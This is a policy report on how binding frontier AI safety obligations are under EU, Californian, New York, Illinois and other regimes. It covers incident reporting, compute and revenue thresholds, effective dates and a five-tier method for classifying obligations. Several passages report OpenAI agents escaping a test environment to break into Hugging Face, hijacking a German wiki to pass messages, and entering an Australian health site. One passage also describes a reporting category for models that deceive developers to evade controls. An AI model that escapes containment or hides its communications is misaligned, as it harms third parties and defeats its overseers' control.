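# The legal status of AI safety obligations under several national regimes: what binds, what persuades and how conflicts are resolved

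## National AI safety regimes and the meaning of legal force

AI safety obligations are duties that developers owe, or have promised to honour, in order to keep powerful AI models from causing serious harm. They appear in statutes, regulators' guidance, codes of practice drafted by appointed experts, and companies' own policies. These documents often use similar wording but differ in legal force. A company that ignores a statute can be fined, while one that drops a public pledge may suffer only some embarrassment. A frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability) usually faces several of these texts at once, from more than one regime. A regime is the set of rules, guidance and enforcing bodies through which one legal order, such as the European Union or the state of California, governs frontier AI.

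### One duty in four kinds of text

The duty to report a serious incident appears in all of these forms. In the European Union, a statute, the AI Act, imposes it. Article 55, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A provider that fails to report such an incident breaks the law, and the Commission can act against it.

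The reporting duty also appears in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The chairs of its safety chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Article 55 of the Act requires reporting without undue delay but sets no number of days, whereas signatories to the Code accept fixed deadlines. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days after the company learns that its model was involved. A signatory that reports on the sixth day has missed its commitment under the Code, but it has broken the law only if six days amounts to undue delay.

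The Code would carry weight in that argument, because Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but its own terms say that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that never signed the Code has no five-day deadline, but it still owes the report and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act. Meta is in that position, according to METR, a research organisation that has compared the main frontier AI laws.

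Guidelines are weaker still. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a draft explaining how providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a separate class under the Act, should report incidents under Article 73. The draft, which an Italian legal site reposted as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly excludes incidents under Article 55, so it does not cover a frontier developer's duty to report incidents involving its models. For those models, the Commission has published a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55. Sending the same information in a different layout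 does not break the law, though a company that does so loses some convenience and perhaps some goodwill.

Whether a company's promise has legal force can depend on where the company makes it. Suppose a developer writes in a blog post that it will tell the public about every serious incident within a week. If no law attaches to the post, breaking the promise mostly damages the company's reputation. But if the developer puts the same sentence in the "frontier AI framework" that large developers must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, the promise becomes enforceable. As METR explains, the state can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

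### One incident under several rules

These differences mattered in practice in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people assumed that the state statutes on incident reporting would apply.

State law probably did not require the breach to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the four categories of reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought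 it unclear whether the breach met every element. But a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records, but it is disputed whether the law required it to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the Act. But MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, found lawmakers and legal experts debating the Act's exemption for research, testing and development, because it is unclear how that exemption applies once a model has left the test and reached real systems. What companies report is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a cautious company may report an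 incident whether or not it thinks it has to.

The public learned the details because OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the breach and let outside investigators in on agreed terms. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and that they agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked. Outsiders have to accept such limits when they need a company's consent to investigate. A regulator with statutory powers of investigation would not have needed OpenAI's consent.

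### Sources of law and binding force

A source of law is whatever gives a rule its authority, such as a constitution, an act of a legislature, a treaty, a court's decision, or a power that the legislature has delegated to an agency. To find the source, one asks who issued the text and under what power. Tone and level of detail are poor guides to a text's authority. The Code of Practice is far more detailed than Article 55 of the AI Act, and its measures read like commands ("Signatories will..."). Even careful summaries use the language of duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), for example, states that "signatories are required" to take additional measures. This fairly describes what signatories have promised, but the AI Act itself does not contain those measures.

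A binding rule is a legal duty that applies to the developer itself and whose breach has a legal consequence. Persuasive guidance is an official reading or recommendation that courts and regulators may weigh but need not follow. Lawyers often call binding rules hard law and nearly everything else that looks like a rule soft law. These terms are convenient but rather crude, since soft law covers both a regulator's considered guideline and a summit pledge. The Code of Practice fits neither category well, because signing is optional but gives signatories a legal advantage. "Recognised instrument" is a better label for a text like this, which does not bind by itself but has a consequence under a binding rule. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without any legal duty to do so.

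Proposals need separate treatment because news reports often present them as law. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, including rapid notification of incidents, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or thresholds. The announcement indicates what Australia plans to require of developers, but it does not yet oblige them to report anything.

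A statute is an act that a legislature has passed. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency adopts under a power granted by statute, and it binds so long as the agency stays within that power. Guidance is the agency's explanation of how it reads the law or what it would like to see. One provision of California's SB 53, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, involves all three. The statute allows the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then meet California's reporting requirements by complying with the designated federal document. A state regulation could thus give some legal force to federal guidance that has none of its own.

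Large developers in New York will have to send the state recurring summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, guidance by the Department of Financial Services sets the quarterly deadlines. A developer that misses a deadline will want to know whether the Act gave the department power to set it.

The European use of "regulation" confuses American readers. The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but the European Parliament and the Council adopted it as legislation, and it applies directly in every member state. It corresponds to an American statute and ranks well above an agency rule.

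A rule also doesn't have to be general to be binding. An order to one company can be as binding as a statute that covers an industry. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive blocking access by non-US citizens to two named models, Mythos and Fable.

### Formal status and practical pressure

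Formal status concerns what a regulator or court could enforce. Practical pressure covers the other reasons a company has to comply, such as the demands of customers and investors, newspaper coverage, and the wish to stay on good terms with an official it will meet again. The two often differ.

Federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a June 2026 framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release. It also lists five developers that have agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A large developer would find it awkward to be the only one missing from that list, even though testing is voluntary. California's SB 53, by contrast, is a statute in force, but the chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee said in August,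 in remarks quoted by Mission Local, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Officials can also put pressure on companies through public remarks. After OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages, the company filed an incident report in Brussels. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson responded that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. A spokesperson's comments to the press cannot create a legal duty, but any sensible compliance lawyer would consider them when drafting the next report.

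Pressure also leads companies to follow rules outside the countries that made them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. That seems plausible, at least for paperwork that costs little to do once. But people in a country without such a rule benefit only as long as the company chooses to follow it there, and they cannot go to their own courts if it stops.

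### Many countries and no common ranking

Developers train a model in one place and offer it in dozens of others. Within a single country, lawyers can usually say which rule prevails, because a constitution overrides a statute and a statute overrides an agency's regulation. No world legislature or court has general authority to decide whether the AI Act or a Californian statute prevails. Each jurisdiction decides for itself whom its rules cover. New York's RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The AI Act covers models on the EU market even if they were trained in California, so a San Francisco company can be subject to both laws.

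According to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, and its technology chief is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. These efforts had not produced an agreement by late November.

National rules keep changing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois enacted such requirements within the following year. Any statement about legal status therefore needs a date, and the table gives it as of December 2026.

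| Regime | Main instrument | Formal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, supported by the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Act: binding rule in force. Code: recognised instrument, voluntary to sign |
| California | SB 53 | Binding statute in force |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted statute, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted statute, in effect from January 2027, with some parts later |
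| United States, federal level | White House Accord on Super Intelligence; pre-release testing by agreement | Voluntary commitments; the bills in Congress are proposals |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services, alongside other agency rules | Binding rules in force |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding statute in force |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute in force that works mainly through government policy and guidance |
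| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute; no statute on frontier AI | Voluntary cooperation |

The right-hand column does not measure how demanding or effective a regime is. Japan has a statute, but it contains little that a developer could breach. Britain has none, yet the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter cited the British institute's recruitment of technical experts as an example for Brussels, while noting that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

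### Who needs the classification, and what errors cost

Developers are the first to need the distinction between binding and voluntary obligations, because they must decide which deadlines go to the legal department and which are a matter of policy. Auditors will need it soon. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, and METR reads the statute as requiring the auditor to check whether the company followed the Act and its own framework. The company may also have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from 2024. An auditor who reports a broken Seoul pledge as a breach of the Illinois statute will be wrong, unless the company copied the pledge into its framework, in which case it may be a breach.

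Regulators and courts must determine which obligations are legally binding whenever they act against a company. The Commission can use the Code to assess compliance, but it must base any fine on the Act. The distinction also matters to journalists, customers and employees who read company statements. A phrase such as "we notified the authorities" does not show whether the law required the notice or whether anyone has checked its contents.

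A developer that mistakes a binding duty to report for a courtesy will tend to finish its own inquiry before reporting to the Commission. This exposes it to fines and deprives the authorities of information while it is still useful. The German wiki incident happened in the spring, and The Next Web reported in September that the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived. That date matters a great deal under a duty to report without undue delay.

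The opposite mistake, treating a recommendation as a command, is often harmful too. A company may spend money unnecessarily or delay a useful product. The worse effect for the public is a false belief that it is protected. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) lists bipartisan bills in Congress that would mandate audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment, none of which had become law by late November. Legislators have little reason to vote for these bills if they believe the voluntary federal framework already compels companies to submit their models for testing.

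## Establishing which regimes reach a developer, and from when

Even a strict statute binds only the companies it covers, and only from the date it takes effect. The RAISE Act already appears in New York's published code, but according to a note on the contents page of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the article takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can breach it before then.

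The first question is whether a duty applies to the developer, and the second is what legal force it has. Whether it applies depends on the territorial link, the model's training compute, the company's revenue, the stage the model has reached and the date, and it is sensible to check these in that order. If one condition is not met, the duty does not apply, but others in the same statute still may, since a company can be too small for most of a statute's duties and still owe the rest.

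### Territorial link

For models, the EU's territorial test is whether the provider has placed the model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, contains the relevant definitions. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

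A San Francisco company places its model on the EU market on the day it opens the model to business customers in Germany, even if it has no office or server in Europe. If it never supplies the model in the Union, it has not placed it on the market there. The Act has a wider rule for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around models. It covers foreign providers of a system whenever someone uses the system's output in the Union. That rule doesn't extend to models.

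A frontier developer based outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the Union market. The representative is a person or company in the Union that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the developer's obligations on its behalf. This gives the Commission a contact within the Union. The Act applies whether or not the developer appoints a representative, so a foreign developer that sells in the Union without one is in breach.

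American states differ in how they define the territorial reach of their laws. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the statute is not restricted to developers based in California and that Governor Newsom framed it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. The lack of an express limit hardly matters for a company headquartered in San Francisco, but for one in Paris with a few Californian customers, a court would have to find the limit in general law on how far a state may regulate conduct elsewhere.

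New York's statute covers only models with a link to the state, but the words "in whole or in part" in the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), make that link easy to establish. Offering the model to New York customers is enough, and a company whose staff run an unreleased model from a Manhattan office would have trouble arguing that it does not operate there. The Act exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

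Illinois uses almost the same phrase but applies it to only one duty. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. The sections on incident reports and frameworks contain no territorial wording, so they are in much the same position as California's.

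### Model threshold

The statutes measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. All three states set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that. China, South Korea and Japan use their own criteria to classify models and companies.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. New York and Illinois use the same formula. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations on the original run and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model crosses the threshold after what the engineers may regard as its main training. A compliance team that recorded only the original run would miss the crossing.

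The threshold applies to each model separately. A company that trains five unrelated models with 3×10^25 operations each has used 1.5×10^26 in all, but it has no frontier model under state law.

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute to train the model. That wording suggests that a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's very large model does not inherit the compute used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* take a similar approach for the EU, where a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has announced that they will guide its enforcement.

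The EU figure also works differently from the American one. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations belongs to its most heavily regulated class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As METR explains, the AI Office may exempt a model above the threshold or decide that the Act's safety duties cover one below it. A provider can later ask for a reassessment. Providers of general-purpose models outside the class have lighter duties.

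State law has no such flexibility. A model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations counts as a frontier model, while a more efficient one trained with 9×10^25 does not, even if it is more dangerous. The fixed threshold is easier for companies to plan around but likely to become outdated sooner, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. California's legislature seems to have expected this. Gluck notes that the state's Department of Technology may recommend updates to the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

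### Company revenue

Crossing 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer" in the three states, but most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain must therefore include the chain's revenue.

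The definition includes revenue from outside the AI business and from sales outside the state. Money from investors doesn't count because it isn't revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars, spend most of it on one very large training run and still fall below the revenue threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use and, once the relevant provision applies, write and follow a frontier AI framework. New York and Illinois also require the disclosure statement, and Illinois requires the annual audit as well.

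The main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has broken a statutory duty, but the attorney general cannot use those clauses to fine it. Other law may impose a consequence, but the developer is still under less legal pressure than the word "shall" suggests.

The EU's test for systemic risk does not depend on revenue. A company with no sales can be the provider of a model with systemic risk if it offers the model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity.

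### Training, internal use and release

Under California and New York law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the statutory threshold, months before it has anything to sell. Illinois also covers a person who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, but its definition doesn't mention intended compute. A company halfway through its first very large training run could therefore argue that it has not yet trained a frontier model under Illinois law, although the argument looks weak.

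Once the model exists, a large developer's summaries must cover the catastrophic risks of using it inside the company, even if it is never released. The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use. The definition excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, so sending an unreleased model to an outside testing group does not trigger the report.

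The EU rules mostly apply later. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research and testing, but this exemption, which was disputed after the Hugging Face breach, ends when a model goes on the market and never covers testing in real-world conditions. METR treats a company as bound once it expects to use more than 10^25 operations on a model that it will deploy in the EU. That reading is compatible with the exemption if the company is preparing a release and has to notify the Commission beforehand. The two are harder to reconcile if the company keeps the model for its own researchers for a year with only a vague plan to sell it.

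Many models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations fall under the EU's safety duties but not the American statutes. The American statutes alone may cover a model above 10^26 operations that its developer never releases outside the company.

### Signature, entry into force, application and enforcement

A law has several dates, and news reports tend to give the most recent. A law is made when it is signed or, in the EU, adopted. It becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force. Companies owe a particular duty from its date of application, and enforcement begins when an authority can penalise them for breaching it. In American state law, entry into force, application and enforcement often start together, while the EU spread them over two years.

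DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the dates for SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives them for the Illinois statute.

| Regime | Signed or adopted | In force or in effect | Duties apply | Penalties available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
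| California | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits, 1 January 2028 | As each duty applies |

The EU column for penalties is the easiest to misread, because the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations began. A provider that released a new model in October 2025 owed the duties immediately, and any provider still out of compliance on 2 August 2026 became exposed to fines at once. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the date for fines, and METR's comparison, updated later that month, still gives 2 August 2026.

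A law's start date can change after the law is signed, as happened in New York. The original bill would have taken effect ninety days after Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, which pointed to March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, an amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 moved the date to 1 January 2027. A company relying on a memo from December 2025 would therefore have had the start date wrong by nine months.

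From January 2027, a large developer that releases a model in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, but the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. Most large developers will have one anyway, because California already requires it.

### A developer with two models

A hypothetical company in San Francisco, with no affiliates, sells its models to customers in the EU, New York and Illinois. It trained its smaller model with 3×10^25 operations and put it on the EU market in May 2025. It used 2×10^26 operations to train its larger model, which was still in training at the start of 2026 and went on sale everywhere that March. Its revenue was $420 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026.

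From 1 January 2026, California treats the company as a frontier developer because it has begun training a model above 10^26 operations. It is not a large frontier developer in 2026, because California counts its 2025 revenue, which was $420 million. It must publish the basic transparency report in March and report any critical safety incident involving the larger model, but it does not need a framework. The smaller model is not a frontier model, so California encourages incident reports about it but does not require them. The New York and Illinois statutes have not taken effect.

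The EU presumes that both models pose systemic risk. The larger one went on sale after 2 August 2025, so the company owes all the duties for it from its release in March, and the EU can impose fines from August. The smaller one was already on sale in May 2025, so the company has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The company's revenue does not affect its duties or deadlines for either model.

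Someone who checked only the compute would wrongly conclude that California required the company to have a framework throughout 2026, and would waste some time drafting one. It would be worse to check the revenue in early 2026, classify the company as "not large" and never check again.

On 1 January 2027, the relevant revenue becomes the $900 million from 2026, so the company is a large frontier developer in all three states from that day. SB 53 has no grace period for writing the framework, so the company should have it ready to publish then. It has had time to prepare, because its 2026 revenue would have passed $500 million in July if the money came in evenly, at $75 million a month.

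New York's duties begin that day too, including its own framework requirement. To keep operating the larger model in New York and Illinois, the company also needs a current disclosure statement in each state, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. It must report critical safety incidents to both states within 72 hours and send them its summaries of internal risk. It does not need New York or Illinois transparency reports for its March 2026 release, because that duty arises when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. The next such release will need them. The EU's extra time for the smaller model runs out in August.

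The company's position in 2028 depends on its 2027 revenue, which it does not know yet. If that revenue is above $500 million, the Illinois framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins, if that means a later start. This company became large a year earlier, so the 90 days do not delay its audit duty. A company with revenue already above the threshold that began its first frontier training run on 1 March 2028 would have until 30 May.

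Suppose instead that revenue fell to $450 million in 2027. The company would stop being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and the audit and the state duties to maintain and follow a framework would lapse. It would remain a frontier developer, so it would still have to report incidents and publish basic transparency reports. In the EU, it would still owe the systemic-risk duties for both models.

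## Sorting an obligation by source and binding force

A developer that knows which regimes apply to it, and from when, still has to work out how binding each duty is. No legislature or international body has published an official ranking of AI safety texts, so this report uses a working method based on ordinary legal distinctions. It sorts each obligation into one of five tiers: binding rule, recognised instrument, persuasive guidance, voluntary commitment or proposal.

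Each provision needs its own classification because one document can contain several levels of binding force. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which is a binding rule. It also encourages reports about less powerful models, which is a recommendation even though it appears in a statute. A third provision directs a state department to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions, which places a duty on the state rather than on developers.

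### Five questions in order

1. Who issued the text, and under what power?
2. Does its wording command or recommend?
3. Does it address the developer, or only the state?
4. What follows from a breach, and who can enforce it?
5. Does another binding rule give it a consequence?

The first question is who issued the text, because the answer often settles how to classify it. A bill, consultation draft or announced plan is a proposal, and the other questions can wait until someone adopts it. A text that a company wrote without a legal duty to do so starts as a voluntary commitment. An agency's text starts as persuasive guidance, unless the agency used a power to make binding rules and stayed within it. In that case, the text starts as a binding rule, as a statute does.

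Wording can lower a provision's tier but cannot raise it. If a statute tells developers what they "should" do, the provision is only persuasive guidance. Agencies without rule-making power often write "must", but the word does not make their guidance binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, coded 94 provisions as requirements and found most of them outside binding law. Some of the strictest were in bills. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have all drafted mandatory risk assessments for providers, but none had enacted them by the end of July 2026.

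Many official texts impose duties on the government. In the same sample, 46 percent of the provisions on assessing systemic risk put the duty on a public authority. A law that orders a ministry to keep a register of AI risks may eventually lead to new rules for developers, but a developer cannot breach that law. Such a provision gets no tier and is recorded as a duty on the state.

Checking whom a provision addresses also identifies duties that fall on other companies. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None places a duty on a company as the provider of a general-purpose model. A developer that also runs a chatbot or a social platform has to check whether the provisions apply to it in that role.

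A breach may lead to a fine, an order to stop, the loss of a licence or a claim for damages, and it helps to name the body that can impose the consequence. A statutory command with no penalty attached is harder to classify, and smaller frontier developers are roughly in this position under the American state laws. Another source of law may supply a consequence. For instance, the developer may have promised a customer that it would obey all applicable law, or someone it harmed may sue for negligence. The provision then remains a binding rule. If a proper search finds no consequence anywhere, this method treats the provision as persuasive guidance. Many lawyers would still call it law, and a developer would be unwise to dispute that with its regulator.

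Only the last question can move a text into a higher category, and answering it means looking outside the document. A binding rule may let a company prove compliance by following a code, or protect a company that follows a guideline from a penalty. It may also oblige a company to keep its own published promises. Guidance or a pledge that a binding rule treats in one of these ways becomes a recognised instrument, as the EU's Code of Practice has. Legal systems differ on how much weight a court or regulator gives such a text.

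### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists faced a similar sorting problem a generation ago with treaties and looser international arrangements. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes "hard" legalisation as a combination of binding obligation, precise terms and suitable delegation to a third party. An arrangement becomes softer when any of these weakens. A companion article, *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, developed the three dimensions.

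Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds the actor, so general principles of law apply to the actor's conduct. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it. Each is a matter of degree, and a text can be high on one and low on another.

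A five-tier ladder mostly measures obligation. Article 55 of the AI Act is high on obligation and delegation, but its phrase "without undue delay" is imprecise. The Code's five-day deadline is very precise but a much weaker obligation. The ladder ranks Article 55 above the deadline, which is correct for deciding whether a company has broken the law, but the Code is more helpful to a compliance officer who wants to know when to send the report.

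Delegation needs some adjustment for national law. It is often doubtful whether any court can hear a dispute between states. Inside a country a court usually can, and the differences lie in whether there is an agency, what it may demand and whether it may impose fines. The question about breach and enforcement covers most of this. None of the five questions covers precision, so the record for each provision should also give its deadline, threshold or test, or note that it has none.

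Adding the three dimensions into a single score would be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article, points out that precision indicates high legalisation but may indicate low delegation. A precise rule leaves less for the body applying it to decide.

The word "soft" also has several meanings. A text can be soft in Abbott and Snidal's sense because it is vague, because it does not bind, or because no third party has authority over it, and a developer would respond differently to each. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that scholars had still not reached consensus about soft law. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, add that hard and soft instruments often work against each other, whereas most earlier writing had treated them as alternatives or complements. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule can back a guideline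 based on a narrow interpretation of it. A developer who follows the guidance may therefore not be complying with the statute.

### A count of provisions in twenty jurisdictions

In a working paper dated August 2026, Schwab and colleagues apply a scheme similar to the five tiers to real texts on a large scale. The paper comes from the AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme at Arcadia Impact. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. The twenty include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which counts as one jurisdiction.

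Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities (including related monitoring), and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 instruments. When a completed search for a jurisdiction turned up nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding, which added 205 records.

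Each instrument was assigned to one of four tiers by its formal legal status, regardless of its practical effect: hard law, soft law, strategy documents, or non-binding texts, which include bills. The wording of each provision was coded separately, so a "must" in a guideline shows up as a mismatch between language and legal form.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) were binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half, followed by the United Kingdom with 12 and South Korea with 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own in force. The largest group, a third of all provisions, consisted of recommendations from bodies without enforcement powers.

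The 22 percent figure overstates what developers owe because it includes duties on courts, platforms and public authorities. The researchers also assigned tiers to whole instruments, so a recommendation inside a statute would be counted under binding law, whereas the five-tier method would call it persuasive guidance. They made one record per section of a text, so a long statute counts for more than a short one regardless of what either requires. They acknowledge that their counts show where governance content is dense rather than where obligations are strong.

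The figures on evaluation matter more to a frontier developer. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were in binding law, and only four of those required an evaluation. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the chapter on evaluation lists two such duties, in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The paper does not explain the difference, so the safe reading is that the EU has such a duty and South Korea may have one.

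The study also offers some evidence that precision and obligation vary independently. Only five of the twenty hard-law instruments in the sample define general-purpose AI or an equivalent term, compared with nearly half of the remaining instruments, where a definition has less legal effect.

Schwab and colleagues exclude any voluntary code whose issuer has no governing function, unless following the code creates a formal presumption of conformity with a hard-law duty already in force. Under such a presumption, a regulator must treat anyone who follows a named standard as complying with the law until someone shows otherwise. Pledges that companies sign in anticipation of a future statute therefore do not count. This rule keeps industry promises that are not recognized in any law from inflating the totals.

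This is a stricter version of the question about linked binding rules, because it requires a presumption of compliance, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Many laws give a code a weaker effect, such as allowing it to be cited as evidence, and the five-tier method counts that as recognition too. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two standards. Schwab and colleagues argue that it confers no presumption, because the AI Act reserves that effect for harmonised standards, yet they include the Code in their data as soft law. Presumably they included it because the Commission backed the drafting, in which case their exclusion of codes without an official issuer would not have applied.

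Some of the study's exclusions make it less useful to developers. It excludes case law on the ground that a court interpreting a text does not create the obligation. That is defensible when counting texts, but a developer that relied on the study's map alone could miss a judgment that had narrowed or struck down a provision. The study also excludes defence and national security, where governments often regulate through unpublished instruments, so a company selling models to a military would learn little from it about the rules for that work.

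The coding also warrants some caution. The team extracted 116 of the 587 records by hand. For the other 471, they used versions of Anthropic's Claude to find passages and propose codes, and a researcher checked every proposed value against the source. Of those 471 records, 98 came from translated text, and the team lacked working proficiency in Korean, German, Arabic and Hebrew. The claim that only the EU has a binding evaluation duty therefore depends partly on a machine-assisted reading of Korean law.

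The paper is also a draft, with some inconsistencies. Its findings treat a resolution on AI in the courts by Brazil's National Council of Justice as hard law, but its reference list labels it soft law. Ten provisions in the sample concern judicial oversight in Brazil, and reclassifying them as soft law could lower the headline share from 22 percent to about 20 percent. The lists of instruments, institutions and definitions are public, but the provision records are available only on request, so most readers cannot redo the count.

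Sorting obligations by provision is more useful than sorting them by country. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That result could help a government see a common weakness, but a developer could not use it to find out whether it must file a report in any of the 24 countries.

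### When guidance changes conduct more than a statute

A regulator's letter may change what companies do faster than a statute that nobody enforces. If that happens often, a scheme that ranks the statute above the letter will lead developers to focus on the wrong text. Schwab and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this objection to formal tiers, which also applies to the tiers they use themselves.

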